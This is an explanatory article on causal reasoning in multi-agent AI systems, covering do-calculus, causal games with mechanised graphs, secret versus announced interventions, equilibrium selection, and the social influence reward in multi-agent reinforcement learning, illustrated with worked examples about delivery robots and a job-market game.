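# Causal reasoning about intervention and influence in multi-agent AI systems

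## Observing, acting and influencing: the basic concepts

Causal reasoning in multi-agent AI systems is the study of how an artificial agent can work out the effects of its actions when other agents share its environment and respond to it. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a trading program, or a language model that negotiates on someone's behalf. The subject draws on the older fields of causal inference, which provides tools for telling causes from correlations, and game theory, which studies decision-makers whose best choices depend on one another.

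Most of the causal vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it starts from the difference between seeing and doing. Pearl's 1994 paper *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with a barometer. A drop in the reading is a reason to expect a storm, but not for someone who caused the drop by tampering with the instrument. Ordinary probability conditions on the same event in both cases ("the barometer reads x"), so it cannot represent the difference.

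Agents can make the same mistake about each other. In a hypothetical example, two delivery robots, A and B, work in one building and respond to the same congestion alert, which sounds half the time. After an alert, each robot leaves the main corridor for a side route with probability 0.9. Without an alert, each does so with probability 0.1. Neither robot affects the other. Anyone who watches them will notice that they tend to reroute together, and may wrongly conclude that sending A down the side route would get B to follow.

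### Causal graphs and open paths

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The graph for the robots has three variables and two arrows:

A reroutes ← alert → B reroutes

A variable's direct causes are its parents, everything upstream of it is an ancestor, and everything downstream is a descendant. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) note in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that an arrow only allows for a direct effect, while a missing arrow rules one out. Leaving out an arrow is therefore the stronger assumption, and a modeller who doubts it should include the arrow.

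The graph also shows which variables can carry information about which others. A path is any route along the arrows, in either direction, that visits no variable twice. Whether it is open or blocked depends on its shape and on what one already knows:

- A chain, X → M → Y, is open until one knows M. If A's rerouting makes A late, the alert is evidence of lateness, but it adds nothing once one knows which route A took.
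- A fork, X ← M → Y, is also open until one knows M. This is the robots' case: A's route is evidence about B's route only for someone who does not know whether the alert sounded.
- A collider, X → M ← Y, works the other way round. It is blocked until one knows M or one of M's descendants. Suppose the side route jams whenever at least one robot takes it. Given a jam, the news that A stayed in the main corridor implies that B did not.

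A longer path is blocked if any one of its links is blocked. A set of variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given that set in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If the set leaves some path open, X and Y are dependent given that set in at least one distribution that fits the graph, but not necessarily in all of them.

### Seeing and doing

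Suppose an observer who cannot hear the alert sees A reroute. A reroutes half the time overall, and in 0.45 of all cases it reroutes after an alert, so the probability that the alert sounded is now 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. The probability that B reroutes follows:

P(B reroutes | A reroutes) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Now suppose an engineer takes over A's controls and steers it onto the side route whatever the alert. A's route no longer carries any news about the alert, which still sounds half the time:

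P(B reroutes | do(A reroutes)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside and cuts the arrows from its usual causes. Any distribution that fits a causal graph is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, and an intervention removes the factor for the variable it sets. For the robots, the product is P(alert) × P(A | alert) × P(B | alert). Intervening on A deletes the middle factor, fixes A at the chosen value and leaves the other two factors unchanged. Apart from the variable it sets, an intervention can change only that variable's descendants, so intervening on A does not change the distribution of B.

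The alert is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. A confounder can exaggerate an effect or even make the worse option look better. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, where age affects both the prescription and the chance of recovery. The physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. For one parameter value in their example, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 do. Yet if the clinic gave all its patients the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. A program that learned from the clinic's records by treating correlations as effects would choose treatment 1, the worse treatment.

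### Structural causal models and the three levels

A structural causal model specifies how each observed variable in a causal graph gets its value. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines it as a set of background variables that the model does not explain, a set of observed variables, a function that fixes each observed variable from its causes and the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables are the only source of randomness. In the robots' case, A's function could be "reroute if and only if the alert sounds, but do the opposite if A's noise variable equals 1", where the noise variable equals 1 with probability 0.1. B has the same function with its own independent noise. An intervention on A replaces A's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged.

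Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels. Association covers what we can infer from observing the system, intervention covers what happens if we act on it, and counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The loosely worded question "does robot B reroute if robot A stays in the main corridor?" has a different answer at each level.

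| Level | Precise question | Probability that B reroutes |
|---|---|---|
| Association | One sees A stay. Does B reroute? | 0.18 |
| Intervention | One makes A stay. Does B reroute? | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | A in fact rerouted. Would B have rerouted had A stayed? | 0.82 |

Computing the counterfactual takes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023, *Reasoning about Causality in Games*). Abduction updates the background variables on what happened: A rerouted, so the alert probably sounded (0.9). Action then sets A to stay. Prediction runs the altered model with the updated background. B still responds to an alert that probably sounded, so the result is 0.82.

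Each level requires more knowledge than the one below. Observed data can be enough to answer questions about associations. Questions about interventions require a graph whose arrows represent causal effects, and questions about counterfactuals generally require the functions that relate the variables. A model that can be used to answer questions at one level can also be used to answer those at lower levels, but not the reverse.

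### The rules of do-calculus

The robot example is easy because it supplies every probability. A deployed agent more often has a record of what happened and a rough idea of the graph, but no chance to experiment. It then needs to know whether it can work out the effect of an action from that record. Pearl calls a causal question identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same observed data also give the same answer to it.

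Do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting a question about interventions as one we can answer from observed data. In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables, and X or W may be empty. The graph conditions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models*.

**Rule 1** covers adding or dropping an observation. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. Once X is set, one can ignore an observation that has no open path to the outcome.

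**Rule 2** lets us exchange an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z removes Z's effects. If no open path between Z and Y remains, nothing confounds them, so observing Z gives the same distribution for Y as setting it.

**Rule 3, adding or dropping an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X or into those members of Z that are not ancestors of any member of W. Roughly, one can ignore an action that cannot affect the outcome. The ancestor condition is needed because observing an effect of Z can reveal something about Z's usual causes, but only if those causes were still setting Z.

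The robots show the rules at work. Write a for "A reroutes", b for "B reroutes" and c for the state of the alert (sounding or silent). Ordinary probability allows one to split the target by the state of the alert:

P(b | do(a)) = Σ_c P(b | do(a), c) × P(c | do(a))

Rule 3 simplifies the last term. Without the arrow from the alert into A, no path connects A to the alert, so P(c | do(a)) = P(c): steering A does not change how often the alert sounds. Rule 2 handles the other term. Without the arrows out of A, the only path from A to B runs back through the alert, and knowing c blocks it, so P(b | do(a), c) = P(b | a, c). Together these give the adjustment formula:

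P(b | do(a)) = Σ_c P(b | a, c) × P(c)

The right-hand side has no do-operator, so a log of alerts and routes is enough to compute it. Whatever A does, B reroutes with probability 0.9 when the alert sounds and 0.1 when it is silent. The result is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, as before. The misleading 0.82 comes from weighting the same two probabilities by P(c | a), which is 0.9 for the alert and 0.1 for silence, instead of by P(c), which is 0.5 for each.

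This derivation does not depend on the missing arrow between the robots. Rule 2 deletes the arrows out of A, so the formula would also hold if A affected B. The formula can therefore test for influence, which is the causal effect of one agent's action or policy on another agent's actions, beliefs or learning. Here it gives 0.5 for both do(A stays) and do(A reroutes), so A's route has no influence on B's.

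The test works only if someone recorded the alert. In a second building with no alert, A might pick its route by a fair coin and B might copy A's choice with probability 0.82. A log of only the two robots' routes would have the same statistics in both buildings. But if we steer A onto the side route, B also takes it with probability 0.82 in the second building and 0.5 in the first. If either explanation could be true, no analysis of that log can determine which one is, however long the log is.

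A causal effect can sometimes be estimated despite a hidden confounder. Pearl considers a gene that might both cause lung cancer and make people crave nicotine. If smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene does not affect tar directly, then data on smoking, tar and cancer are enough to estimate the effect of smoking on cancer. One estimates the effect of smoking on tar, then the effect of tar on cancer while adjusting for smoking, and combines the two. The three rules justify each step. Two groups proved in 2006 that the rules are also complete, meaning that if no sequence of applications removes the do-operator from a causal effect, the effect is not identifiable from that graph and observed data alone. This guarantee depends on the graph being correct, and the calculus cannot correct for an arrow that the modeller wrongly left out.

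### Policies, utilities and equilibria

So far the robots have followed fixed habits. Game theory adds the idea that an agent has reasons for its habits and may change them.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action given what it observes. It may involve chance, as in "after an alert, reroute with probability 0.9". An intervention can replace a whole policy as well as a single action. To compute the effect of replacing a policy, Pearl finds the effect of each action in each situation where the new policy would choose it, then averages over how often those situations arise.

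Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome serves an agent's goal. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard assumption is that the agent prefers the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

An influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for decisions and for the utilities that agents pursue. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses, and the decision has no probabilities until the agent's policy supplies them. A diagram for robot A alone would have an arrow from the alert to A's choice of route, and arrows from that choice and from the traffic to A's utility. However, Hammond and colleagues note that in many influence diagrams, decisions act as interventions but the arrows among the other variables need not be causal, so not every such diagram can answer a question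 about intervening on those other variables.

A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected utility, given the other agents' policies. For example, suppose the main corridor is worth 3 to a robot that has it to itself and 1 to a robot that shares it, while the side route is always worth 2. Suppose also that the alert is faulty and carries no information about other traffic. After an alert, B takes the side route with probability 0.9, so the main corridor is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 to A, which is more than 2. Without an alert, it is worth only 1.2, which is less than 2. A's best response to B's policy is therefore to take the main corridor after an alert and the side route otherwise, which is the opposite of what the alert suggests.

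A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The robots' original habits are not an equilibrium, since A would gain by switching. If A always takes the main corridor and B always takes the side route, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, and so is the same arrangement with the roles reversed. Games often have several equilibria, so knowing that every agent is choosing well may not be enough to predict what they will do.

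### The difficulty that other agents add

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example steers A onto the side route permanently. If B keeps its old policy, it reroutes with probability 0.5. But B's operator may hear of the change and retrain B to suit it. The main corridor is now free and worth 3 to B, while the side route is worth 2, so B's best response is never to reroute, and the probability is 0. The question "what happens to B if we make A reroute?" therefore has two answers, depending on whether B can adapt.

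The problem with do(A reroutes) is the assumption that an intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged, not the arithmetic. That assumption is often reasonable for a barometer or a drug, since tampering with a barometer doesn't change how the weather works. But other agents do change their policies, sometimes because of the intervention itself. Bareinboim and colleagues set this problem aside by treating all other agents as part of the environment, which is adequate as long as those agents' policies stay fixed. Hammond and colleagues argue that causal questions are often harder with several agents because answering them requires tracking how the agents' strategies depend on one another, as well as how events do.

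These dependencies can also be circular, with A's best policy depending on B's and B's on A's, whereas the standard rules of do-calculus assume a graph without loops. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) proves versions of all three rules for a class of models that allows loops, using a modified test of separation. Applying these rules still requires knowing how B's policy depends on A's, and researchers disagree about where that knowledge should come from.

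The first view includes the other agents and their policies in the causal graph, which turns the influence diagram into a causal game. In the second view, an agent learns from interaction how its actions change what the others do, without anyone specifying the full graph beforehand. In the third view, an agent's choice is tied to what others predict and choose, so the choice may be evidence about their behaviour as well as a cause of it.

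## The first view: model the other agents inside the causal graph

The effect of steering robot A on robot B depends on whether B's operator learns of the change and retrains B. An ordinary causal graph cannot distinguish these two cases because it includes the robots' routes but not the policies that choose them. The first view adds the policies to the graph, so that a change to A can alter B's policy.

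Hammond and colleagues have developed this view in the most detail. They relabel some variables in an ordinary causal graph as decisions, and argue that the model also needs arrows between the mechanisms that set the variables, because agents choose their policies in light of one another's.

### From influence diagrams to causal games

The framework builds on multi-agent influence diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch set out in 2003. These diagrams extend the influence diagram to several agents by assigning each decision and each utility to one of them. The traditional alternative, a game tree, needs a separate node for each history that could lead to a move, so it can have exponentially more nodes than the diagram has variables.

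Every arrow in a causal game must be causal. More exactly, filling in any policies the agents might adopt must produce a causal graph whose probabilities correctly give the effect of every intervention. Koller and Milch did not need this condition because their goal was to represent and solve games efficiently.

Hammond and colleagues use a version of the economist Michael Spence's job-market game as their running example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university, which lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. A firm then uses an automated hiring system to decide whether to offer the worker a job. The system receives data on whether the worker has a degree but not on whether the worker is lazy. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working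 person, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard-working one away.

| Worker | Payoffs with a job (worker, firm) | Payoffs without a job (worker, firm) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

In the causal game, arrows run from temperament to education and from education to the job offer. All three variables affect the worker's utility, while only temperament and the job offer affect the firm's. There is no arrow from temperament to the job offer, because the firm cannot see temperament. The probability of any course of events is a product:

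P(temperament) × P(education | temperament) × P(job offer | education)

The worker's policy supplies the middle factor and the firm's policy supplies the last one.

### Policies as variables

Hammond and colleagues next give every variable an extra parent, its mechanism variable, which stands for the rule or distribution that sets it. The mechanism variable for temperament is the proportion of workers who are hard-working, and the one for a decision is the agent's policy. They call the enlarged diagram a mechanised graph.

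Arrows between mechanism variables show which mechanisms each policy depends on, and a rationality relation describes how the policy depends on them. For each setting of those mechanisms, the relation lists the policies the agent might choose. It must list at least one and may list several, because an agent can be indifferent between policies. Under the best-response relation, the list contains the policies with the highest expected utility. A different relation could describe an agent that accepts any policy close enough to the best, or one that acts at random.

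A rational outcome is a set of policies that satisfies every agent's relation. If each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

In principle, a policy could depend on every other mechanism in the game, but usually some of them make no difference. A mechanism is relevant to a policy if changing that mechanism alone can change which policies the agent might choose. For best responses, one can test relevance from the graph without knowing any payoffs or probabilities. Start with the graph in which each variable has its mechanism variable attached, but with no arrows between mechanisms. A mechanism is relevant to the policy for a decision if and only if at least one of these paths is open:

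- a path from the mechanism to one of the agent's utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything the agent observes when making it
- a path from the mechanism to something the agent observes when making the decision, given nothing

The worker's policy passes this test for the firm's decision. One path runs from the worker's policy to education, back to temperament, and on to the firm's utility. Education is a collider on that path, and the firm observes education, so the path is open. How strongly a degree indicates hard work depends on which workers choose to study.

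The worker's payoffs fail the test because every path from them to the firm's utility is blocked at the worker's own utility, a collider that the firm does not observe. So a firm that knows how workers behave does not also need to know their payoffs. A subsidy for students could still affect hiring, but only by changing the worker's policy.

The firm's policy is also relevant to the worker's, since a degree is worth more if firms hire graduates. The two policies therefore depend on each other, which creates a loop in the mechanised graph, even though the graph of temperament, education and hiring has none. We can handle the loop by looking for pairs of policies that satisfy both relations at once.

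### The three kinds of equilibrium

Suppose the firm believes that an applicant is hard-working with probability b. It expects 3b − 2(1 − b) = 5b − 2 from hiring and −b from rejecting. It therefore prefers to hire if b is above 1/3 and is indifferent if b is exactly 1/3. The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

- In the no-study equilibrium, no worker goes to university. Lacking a degree is no sign of anything, so b stays at 1/2 and the firm hires. If a graduate did apply, the firm would hire them with some probability q. This can be anything from 0 to 1, because no graduate ever applies. The worker's expected utility is 5.
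- In the partial-study equilibrium, lazy workers never go and hard-working ones go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and 4/5 of non-graduates. A hard-working worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 4/5 × 5 = 4 without one, so either choice is a best response. One third of non-graduates are hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent about hiring them. The worker's expected utility is 4.
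- In the all-study equilibrium, every worker goes. The firm hires graduates, and would hire a non-graduate with probability 3/5 at most. A lazy worker gets 3 by going and no more than 3 by staying away. The worker's expected utility is the average of 4 and 3, which is 7/2.

If we only learn that a worker went to university, we can rule out the no-study equilibrium. In the partial-study equilibrium, such a worker must be hard-working and gets 4. In the all-study equilibrium, the worker gets 7/2 on average, as before.

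### Secret and announced interventions

Now suppose that, after both sides have settled on their policies, someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing. This is a post-policy intervention, which no agent can adapt to. It cuts the arrow from temperament to education and leaves both policies in place. Since the worker may be of either type, the average cost of university is 3/2.

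In the partial-study and all-study equilibria the firm hires every graduate, so the worker gets 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. In the no-study equilibrium the firm hires a graduate with probability q, so the worker gets 5q − 3/2. Hammond and colleagues list only −3/2 and 7/2 as answers, but these are the ends of a range. If q is 1/2, for example, the worker gets 1.

A pre-policy intervention is one that agents know about before they choose their policies. In the paper's example, a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this. Having a degree is then unrelated to temperament. The firm believes each applicant is hard-working with probability 1/2, so it hires everyone. The worker always gets the job and half the time loses utility by going to university, so the worker's expected utility is 5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4.

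Compulsory university and a lottery are different policies, so these two results do not isolate the effect of the firm's knowledge. One can do that by working out each policy both ways:

| Intervention | Worker's utility if the firm does not know | Worker's utility if the firm knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| A lottery sends half | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

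In the secret versions, the firm applies a policy that suited a different population of graduates. At worst, it rejects all graduates because it has never had a reason to plan for them. In the announced versions, it works out what a degree now means and adjusts its policy.

In the mechanised graph, the secret intervention acts on the worker's education, while the announced one acts on the worker's policy. The worker's policy has an arrow into the firm's policy, so the announced intervention also affects the firm's policy. The distinction depends on what the firm knows when it chooses its policy, not on the timing of events.

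The lottery is also the best argument for building an explicit model. The original game has no equilibrium in which both types of worker go to university with probability 1/2, so no record of equilibrium play, however long, would show how firms respond to such a lottery. The causal game can still predict their response, because it represents firms' reasons for hiring as well as their usual behaviour.

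### Counterfactuals in games

One counterfactual question is how well off a worker who did not go to university would have been if they had gone. Answering it takes the same three steps as in an ordinary structural causal model, repeated for each equilibrium that fits the observation.

In the partial-study equilibrium, the abduction step lowers the probability that the worker is hard-working from 1/2 to 1/3, because the worker did not go to university. The action step sends this worker to university and leaves the policies unchanged. The prediction step finds that the firm hires the worker, as it hires all graduates. The average cost of university is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, so the worker would have received 10/3 on average. This is less than the 7/2 for a worker picked at random, because not going to university is evidence of laziness.

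In the no-study equilibrium, everyone stays away, so the observation is no evidence about temperament and the answer is again 5q − 3/2. The all-study equilibrium is inconsistent with the observation. Hammond and colleagues report 7/2 as the only answer to this question, but with their payoffs it is correct only in the no-study equilibrium with q = 1.

Counterfactuals also require two modelling choices that interventions do not. One concerns randomness. Suppose a firm hires half of graduates and half of non-graduates, and it rejects a non-graduate. If the firm tosses a separate coin for each kind of applicant, the same person with a degree would have had an even chance. If it tosses one coin for both, they would still have been rejected. The firm's policy is the same in both cases, so observing its behaviour could not reveal which method it uses. Hammond and colleagues assume a separate coin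 for each situation and each policy an agent might use.

If agents would have known about the imagined change, the other choice is which policies to carry over from the actual world. The simplest rule is to recompute all of them, and the paper adopts it for most purposes. But this can discard evidence, since the observation may have revealed the policy of an agent that the change could not affect. A more careful rule keeps the policies of all such agents and recomputes the rest.

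### Interventions that only some agents see

So far, either every agent has known of an intervention or none has. Many real cases fall in between. A worker may have another job offer that the firm does not know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that the worker does not know about. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the framework to cover such cases. They build every intervention out of four primitive operations:

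- fixing an ordinary variable, which replaces its distribution and may change its parents, as when someone forces the worker to go to university
- fixing a mechanism variable, which replaces a policy, a payoff rule or the way an agent chooses its policy, as the lottery does
- adding an ordinary variable, such as an aptitude test that the firm can see
- removing an ordinary variable

They prove that each of the four operations is a valid causal intervention and that every causal intervention is some combination of them. The proof of the second claim turns the old game into the new one by adding all the new game's variables, removing all the old game's, and attaching the new rationality relations. The theorem does not help anyone find a good intervention. The same operations can represent a tax or an agent's public commitment to a policy.

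An operation on ordinary variables can also change which mechanisms are relevant to which policies. Suppose a regulator hides applicants' education from the firm. This removes both the arrow from education to the job offer and the firm's reason to care about the worker's policy, so the loop between the two policies disappears. One therefore has to repeat the relevance test after such a change.

Mishra and colleagues handle partial knowledge by arranging the operations in a sequence of batches, so that each agent's view of the game matches the game's state at some point in the sequence. If two agents have seen unrelated changes, the sequence can apply one change, undo it and then apply the other. At each point, one solves the game in its current state, fixes the policies of the agents who will see nothing further, and applies the next batch. The extreme cases are interventions that everyone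 sees and interventions that no one sees.

The example is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other serves five years. In the only equilibrium, both defect and serve a combined four years. A designer then changes the rules so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice.

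Bob still defects. If Alice assumes that Bob has seen the same rules, she finds two equilibria in pure policies, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she picks between cooperating and defecting at random, the expected total is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 4 = 4.5 years. Offering the reward made the outcome worse because only Alice knew about it.

This result depends on Alice's mistake about Bob. If she knew that no one had told him, she would expect him to defect and would defect too. The method tracks which changes each agent has seen, but the example gives Alice no beliefs about what Bob has seen. Among capable agents, such beliefs could matter as much as the changes.

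### Several equilibria, several answers

A common complaint about the first view is that it often fails to give a single prediction. For example, the answer "between −3/2 and 7/2" may not satisfy someone who wants to know what happens if they secretly send a worker to university.

Hammond and colleagues reply that the range is the right answer if nothing in the model favours one equilibrium over another. Some conclusions still hold in every equilibrium, and sometimes those are enough. For example, secretly forcing the worker into university never raises their utility. It lowers it from 5 to at most 7/2 in the no-study equilibrium and from 4 to 7/2 in the partial-study equilibrium, and leaves it at 7/2 in the all-study equilibrium.

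Another reply is to impose stricter standards of rationality, which game theorists use to rule out implausible equilibria. Trembling-hand perfection, for example, requires policies to remain sensible if agents occasionally make mistakes. This does not help much here, because in the no-study equilibrium the only graduates would be workers who went to university by mistake. The firm is right to reject them if lazy workers make that mistake much more often than hard-working ones, and right to hire them if both types make it equally often. So q can still be 0 or 1, and the full range of answers remains possible.

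*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) treats the rule for selecting an equilibrium as part of the model. An equilibrium causal game specifies the players, their payoffs and information, the type of equilibrium, the selection rule and what an outside observer can measure. An intervention can fix a variable, change a payoff, add or remove players, or replace the selection rule. After each change, one solves for the new equilibrium.

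They also give conditions under which there is only one equilibrium, so no selection rule is needed. The main condition is that agents' responses to each other die down. In a hypothetical example, two sellers each raise their price by 50 cents when the other raises its price by a dollar. If a tax pushes the first seller's price up by a dollar, the second adds 50 cents, the first adds another 25 cents, and so on. The prices settle at increases of about $1.33 and $0.67. If each seller instead added two dollars for every dollar the other added, the prices would rise without limit.

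A linear model can have a unique equilibrium even if the agents' responses to each other do not die down, but then the agents may never reach it by responding step by step. Imperfect rationality can also make the equilibrium unique. Dadgostari and Nazemi find that a single equilibrium remains if agents choose better actions more often, but not always, and are not too sensitive to payoffs.

For games like the job market, though, a selection rule gives a single answer only if the modeller knows which rule the agents follow. Writing the rule down makes the assumption visible and testable, but does not establish which rule is right.

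### What the modeller has to know

A causal game requires the graph, the probabilities, every agent's utilities and a description of how each agent chooses. Hammond and colleagues also assume a common prior, meaning that all agents know the probabilities and payoffs of the game. Agents can still have private information. The firm knows that half of workers are lazy, but not whether a given worker is. Hammond and colleagues say that one could relax the assumption, but that this would add complications, which they leave aside.

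The assumption of a shared game is strong for AI systems from different developers, which may understand the situation quite differently. The work on partly visible interventions relaxes this assumption for changes to the game, but the agents still start from the same game. The framework is more flexible about rationality, since a rationality relation can describe an agent that makes systematic mistakes, provided the modeller knows what those mistakes are.

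Watching the agents can fail completely to reveal the missing pieces. Dadgostari and Nazemi study linear systems of two or more variables that settle into equilibrium, where the observer knows neither which variables affect which nor how the sensors combine them. They show that watching such a system, for however long, puts no limits on what the interaction strengths could be.

Experiments can fill the gap under further conditions, such as non-Gaussian noise. But the experimenter must change the mechanisms of every variable, or of all but one if that one directly affects all the others. Knowing part of the graph beforehand can reduce that number. Few people who deploy an agent among other people's agents could experiment on nearly all of them, so they would have to rely heavily on prior knowledge of the graph.

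This may be one reason the framework has seen little use. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) reviews the field and concludes that practical applications remain limited despite progress in theory. It adds that researchers often avoid causal and game-theoretic models even when the two aren't combined, because they find them hard to understand and implement.

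Hammond and colleagues' main applied case is British home insurance. Insurers charged new customers less than renewing ones, and the regulator proposed banning the practice to protect customers. Hammond and colleagues used market data to build a causal game with two insurers and a customer, and treated the ban as a pre-policy intervention. In the game's solution, one insurer responds by charging everyone £288 and the other by charging everyone £250, and the customer's average benefit falls from £52 to about £23.

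However, those prices are not an equilibrium under the payoffs in the paper. Switching costs an active shopper £38, so at these prices the first insurer's active customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they leave, the first insurer could keep them by charging £287. If they stay, the second insurer gains nothing from its low price and would do better to raise it. The case illustrates a question that needs a model of adaptation, but it is not evidence that the ban would backfire.

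### The cost of solving the model

Even a correct model may take too much computation to solve. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, analyzes the complexity of the main problems in multi-agent influence diagrams. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that no one knows how to solve efficiently in general. It is also hard to determine whether an agent could reach a given level of utility while everyone else's policy stays the same. This problem becomes tractable in general only if the graph is simple enough for probabilities to be easy to compute and the agent makes few decisions.

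Most of this difficulty comes from game theory, not from the causal graph. Finding an equilibrium is already PPAD-hard for games written as payoff tables, and a graph can sometimes make this easier by showing which parts of the game can be solved separately. Suppose the firm in the job-market example cared about whether the worker had a degree and not about temperament. The worker's policy would then matter to the firm only through the second kind of path in the relevance test, by affecting which levels of education the firm sees. The firm could work out its best response to each level of education, including any that no worker chooses, without considering the worker's policy, so its decision could be solved first and the worker's afterwards. The game tree for the same situation has no separable parts, because the firm still cannot tell which type of worker it faces. Fox reports that, in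 the best case, using this kind of structure makes finding an equilibrium exponentially faster than with a tree.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, take the idea of separable parts further. They define causal decision models with open inputs, which are variables whose values come from outside the model. A modeler can connect the output of one model to the input of another, or split a large model where its parts connect this way. Their simplest example is a consumer who lives for two periods and decides how much to spend in each. Only savings connect the two periods, so the modeler can calculate the value of entering the second period with any given amount of savings, then use those values to solve the first.

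A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time. It can also include limits on the agent's thinking, because what the agent remembers is a variable in the model, and remembering can lower the agent's payoff. In standard models of decisions under uncertainty, by contrast, the agent draws the right conclusions from everything it has observed. Structural causal decision processes would therefore suit AI agents with limited memory or computing power, but Benthall and Lujan have so far defined them only for a single agent. They leave games with several agents, and methods for finding their equilibria, to future work.

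## The second view: learn from interaction how one's actions change what others do

A causal game for two robots is small enough to draw by hand. In a warehouse with 200 robots, there are 39,800 ordered pairs in which one robot might affect another, and the effects change as the robots move. Drawing that graph by hand would be impractical, and specifying every robot's utilities would be even harder.

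On the second view, a robot needs to know only how its own actions affect the robots around it, not the whole graph. It is well placed to learn this because it chooses its own actions, can vary them, and has a record of what it observed before each choice. After enough encounters, it can predict how a neighbour will respond to each action it might take. It can then compare what the neighbour did with what the neighbour would probably have done if the robot had acted differently.

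Most work on this idea uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The designer adds a bonus for influencing other agents, hoping agents that respond to one another will also learn to coordinate.

### The social influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an agent a bonus when its action changes what another agent is likely to do. If A has just acted and B is about to, the calculation goes as follows:

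1. Find the probability of each action B might take, given what A did and what B observes.
2. Replace A's action with each action A could have taken, keep everything else fixed, and find B's probabilities again.
3. Average these results, weighting each by the probability that A would have chosen that action. The average is the best prediction of B's behaviour for someone who knows the situation but not what A did.
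4. Measure how far B's probabilities in step 1 are from the average in step 3.

The usual measure for the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a is A's action and b is B's, the bonus is:

Σ_b P(b | a) × ln [P(b | a) / P(b)]

Here P(b) is the averaged policy from step 3, and every probability also depends on the situation. If there are several other agents, A's bonus is the sum over all of them. A then learns from a weighted sum of this bonus and its ordinary reward.

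Suppose B acts with probability 0.9 after A's signal and 0.1 without it, and A signals half the time. B's averaged probability of acting is 0.5, so the bonus for signalling is:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A earns the same bonus by staying silent, because silence moves B's probability equally far in the other direction. The average bonus over A's actions is the mutual information between A's action and B's, which measures how much one can learn about either action from the other.

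The bonus depends on how often A signals as well as on how B responds. In the table below, B always responds to a signal in the same way, and only the frequency of A's signals changes.

| How often A signals | Bonus for signalling (nats) | Bonus for silence (nats) | Average bonus (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| One time in ten | 1.24 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Always | 0 | – | 0 |

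A receives a large bonus for a rare signal because the signal is unexpected. If A always signals, it receives no bonus, even though B would behave very differently if A stopped. The bonus therefore encourages A to vary its behaviour in ways that B responds to, which is not quite the same as having a large causal effect on B.

### When a learned effect is causal

The delivery robots from the earlier example tend to reroute together only because both receive the same alert. A robot that calculated its bonus from the raw frequencies in their log would therefore get 0.22 nats for influence it does not have.

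In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues avoid this by using B's actual policy. They feed B's policy network a different action by A and leave B's observations and memory unchanged. If A's route doesn't affect the network's output, the bonus is zero.

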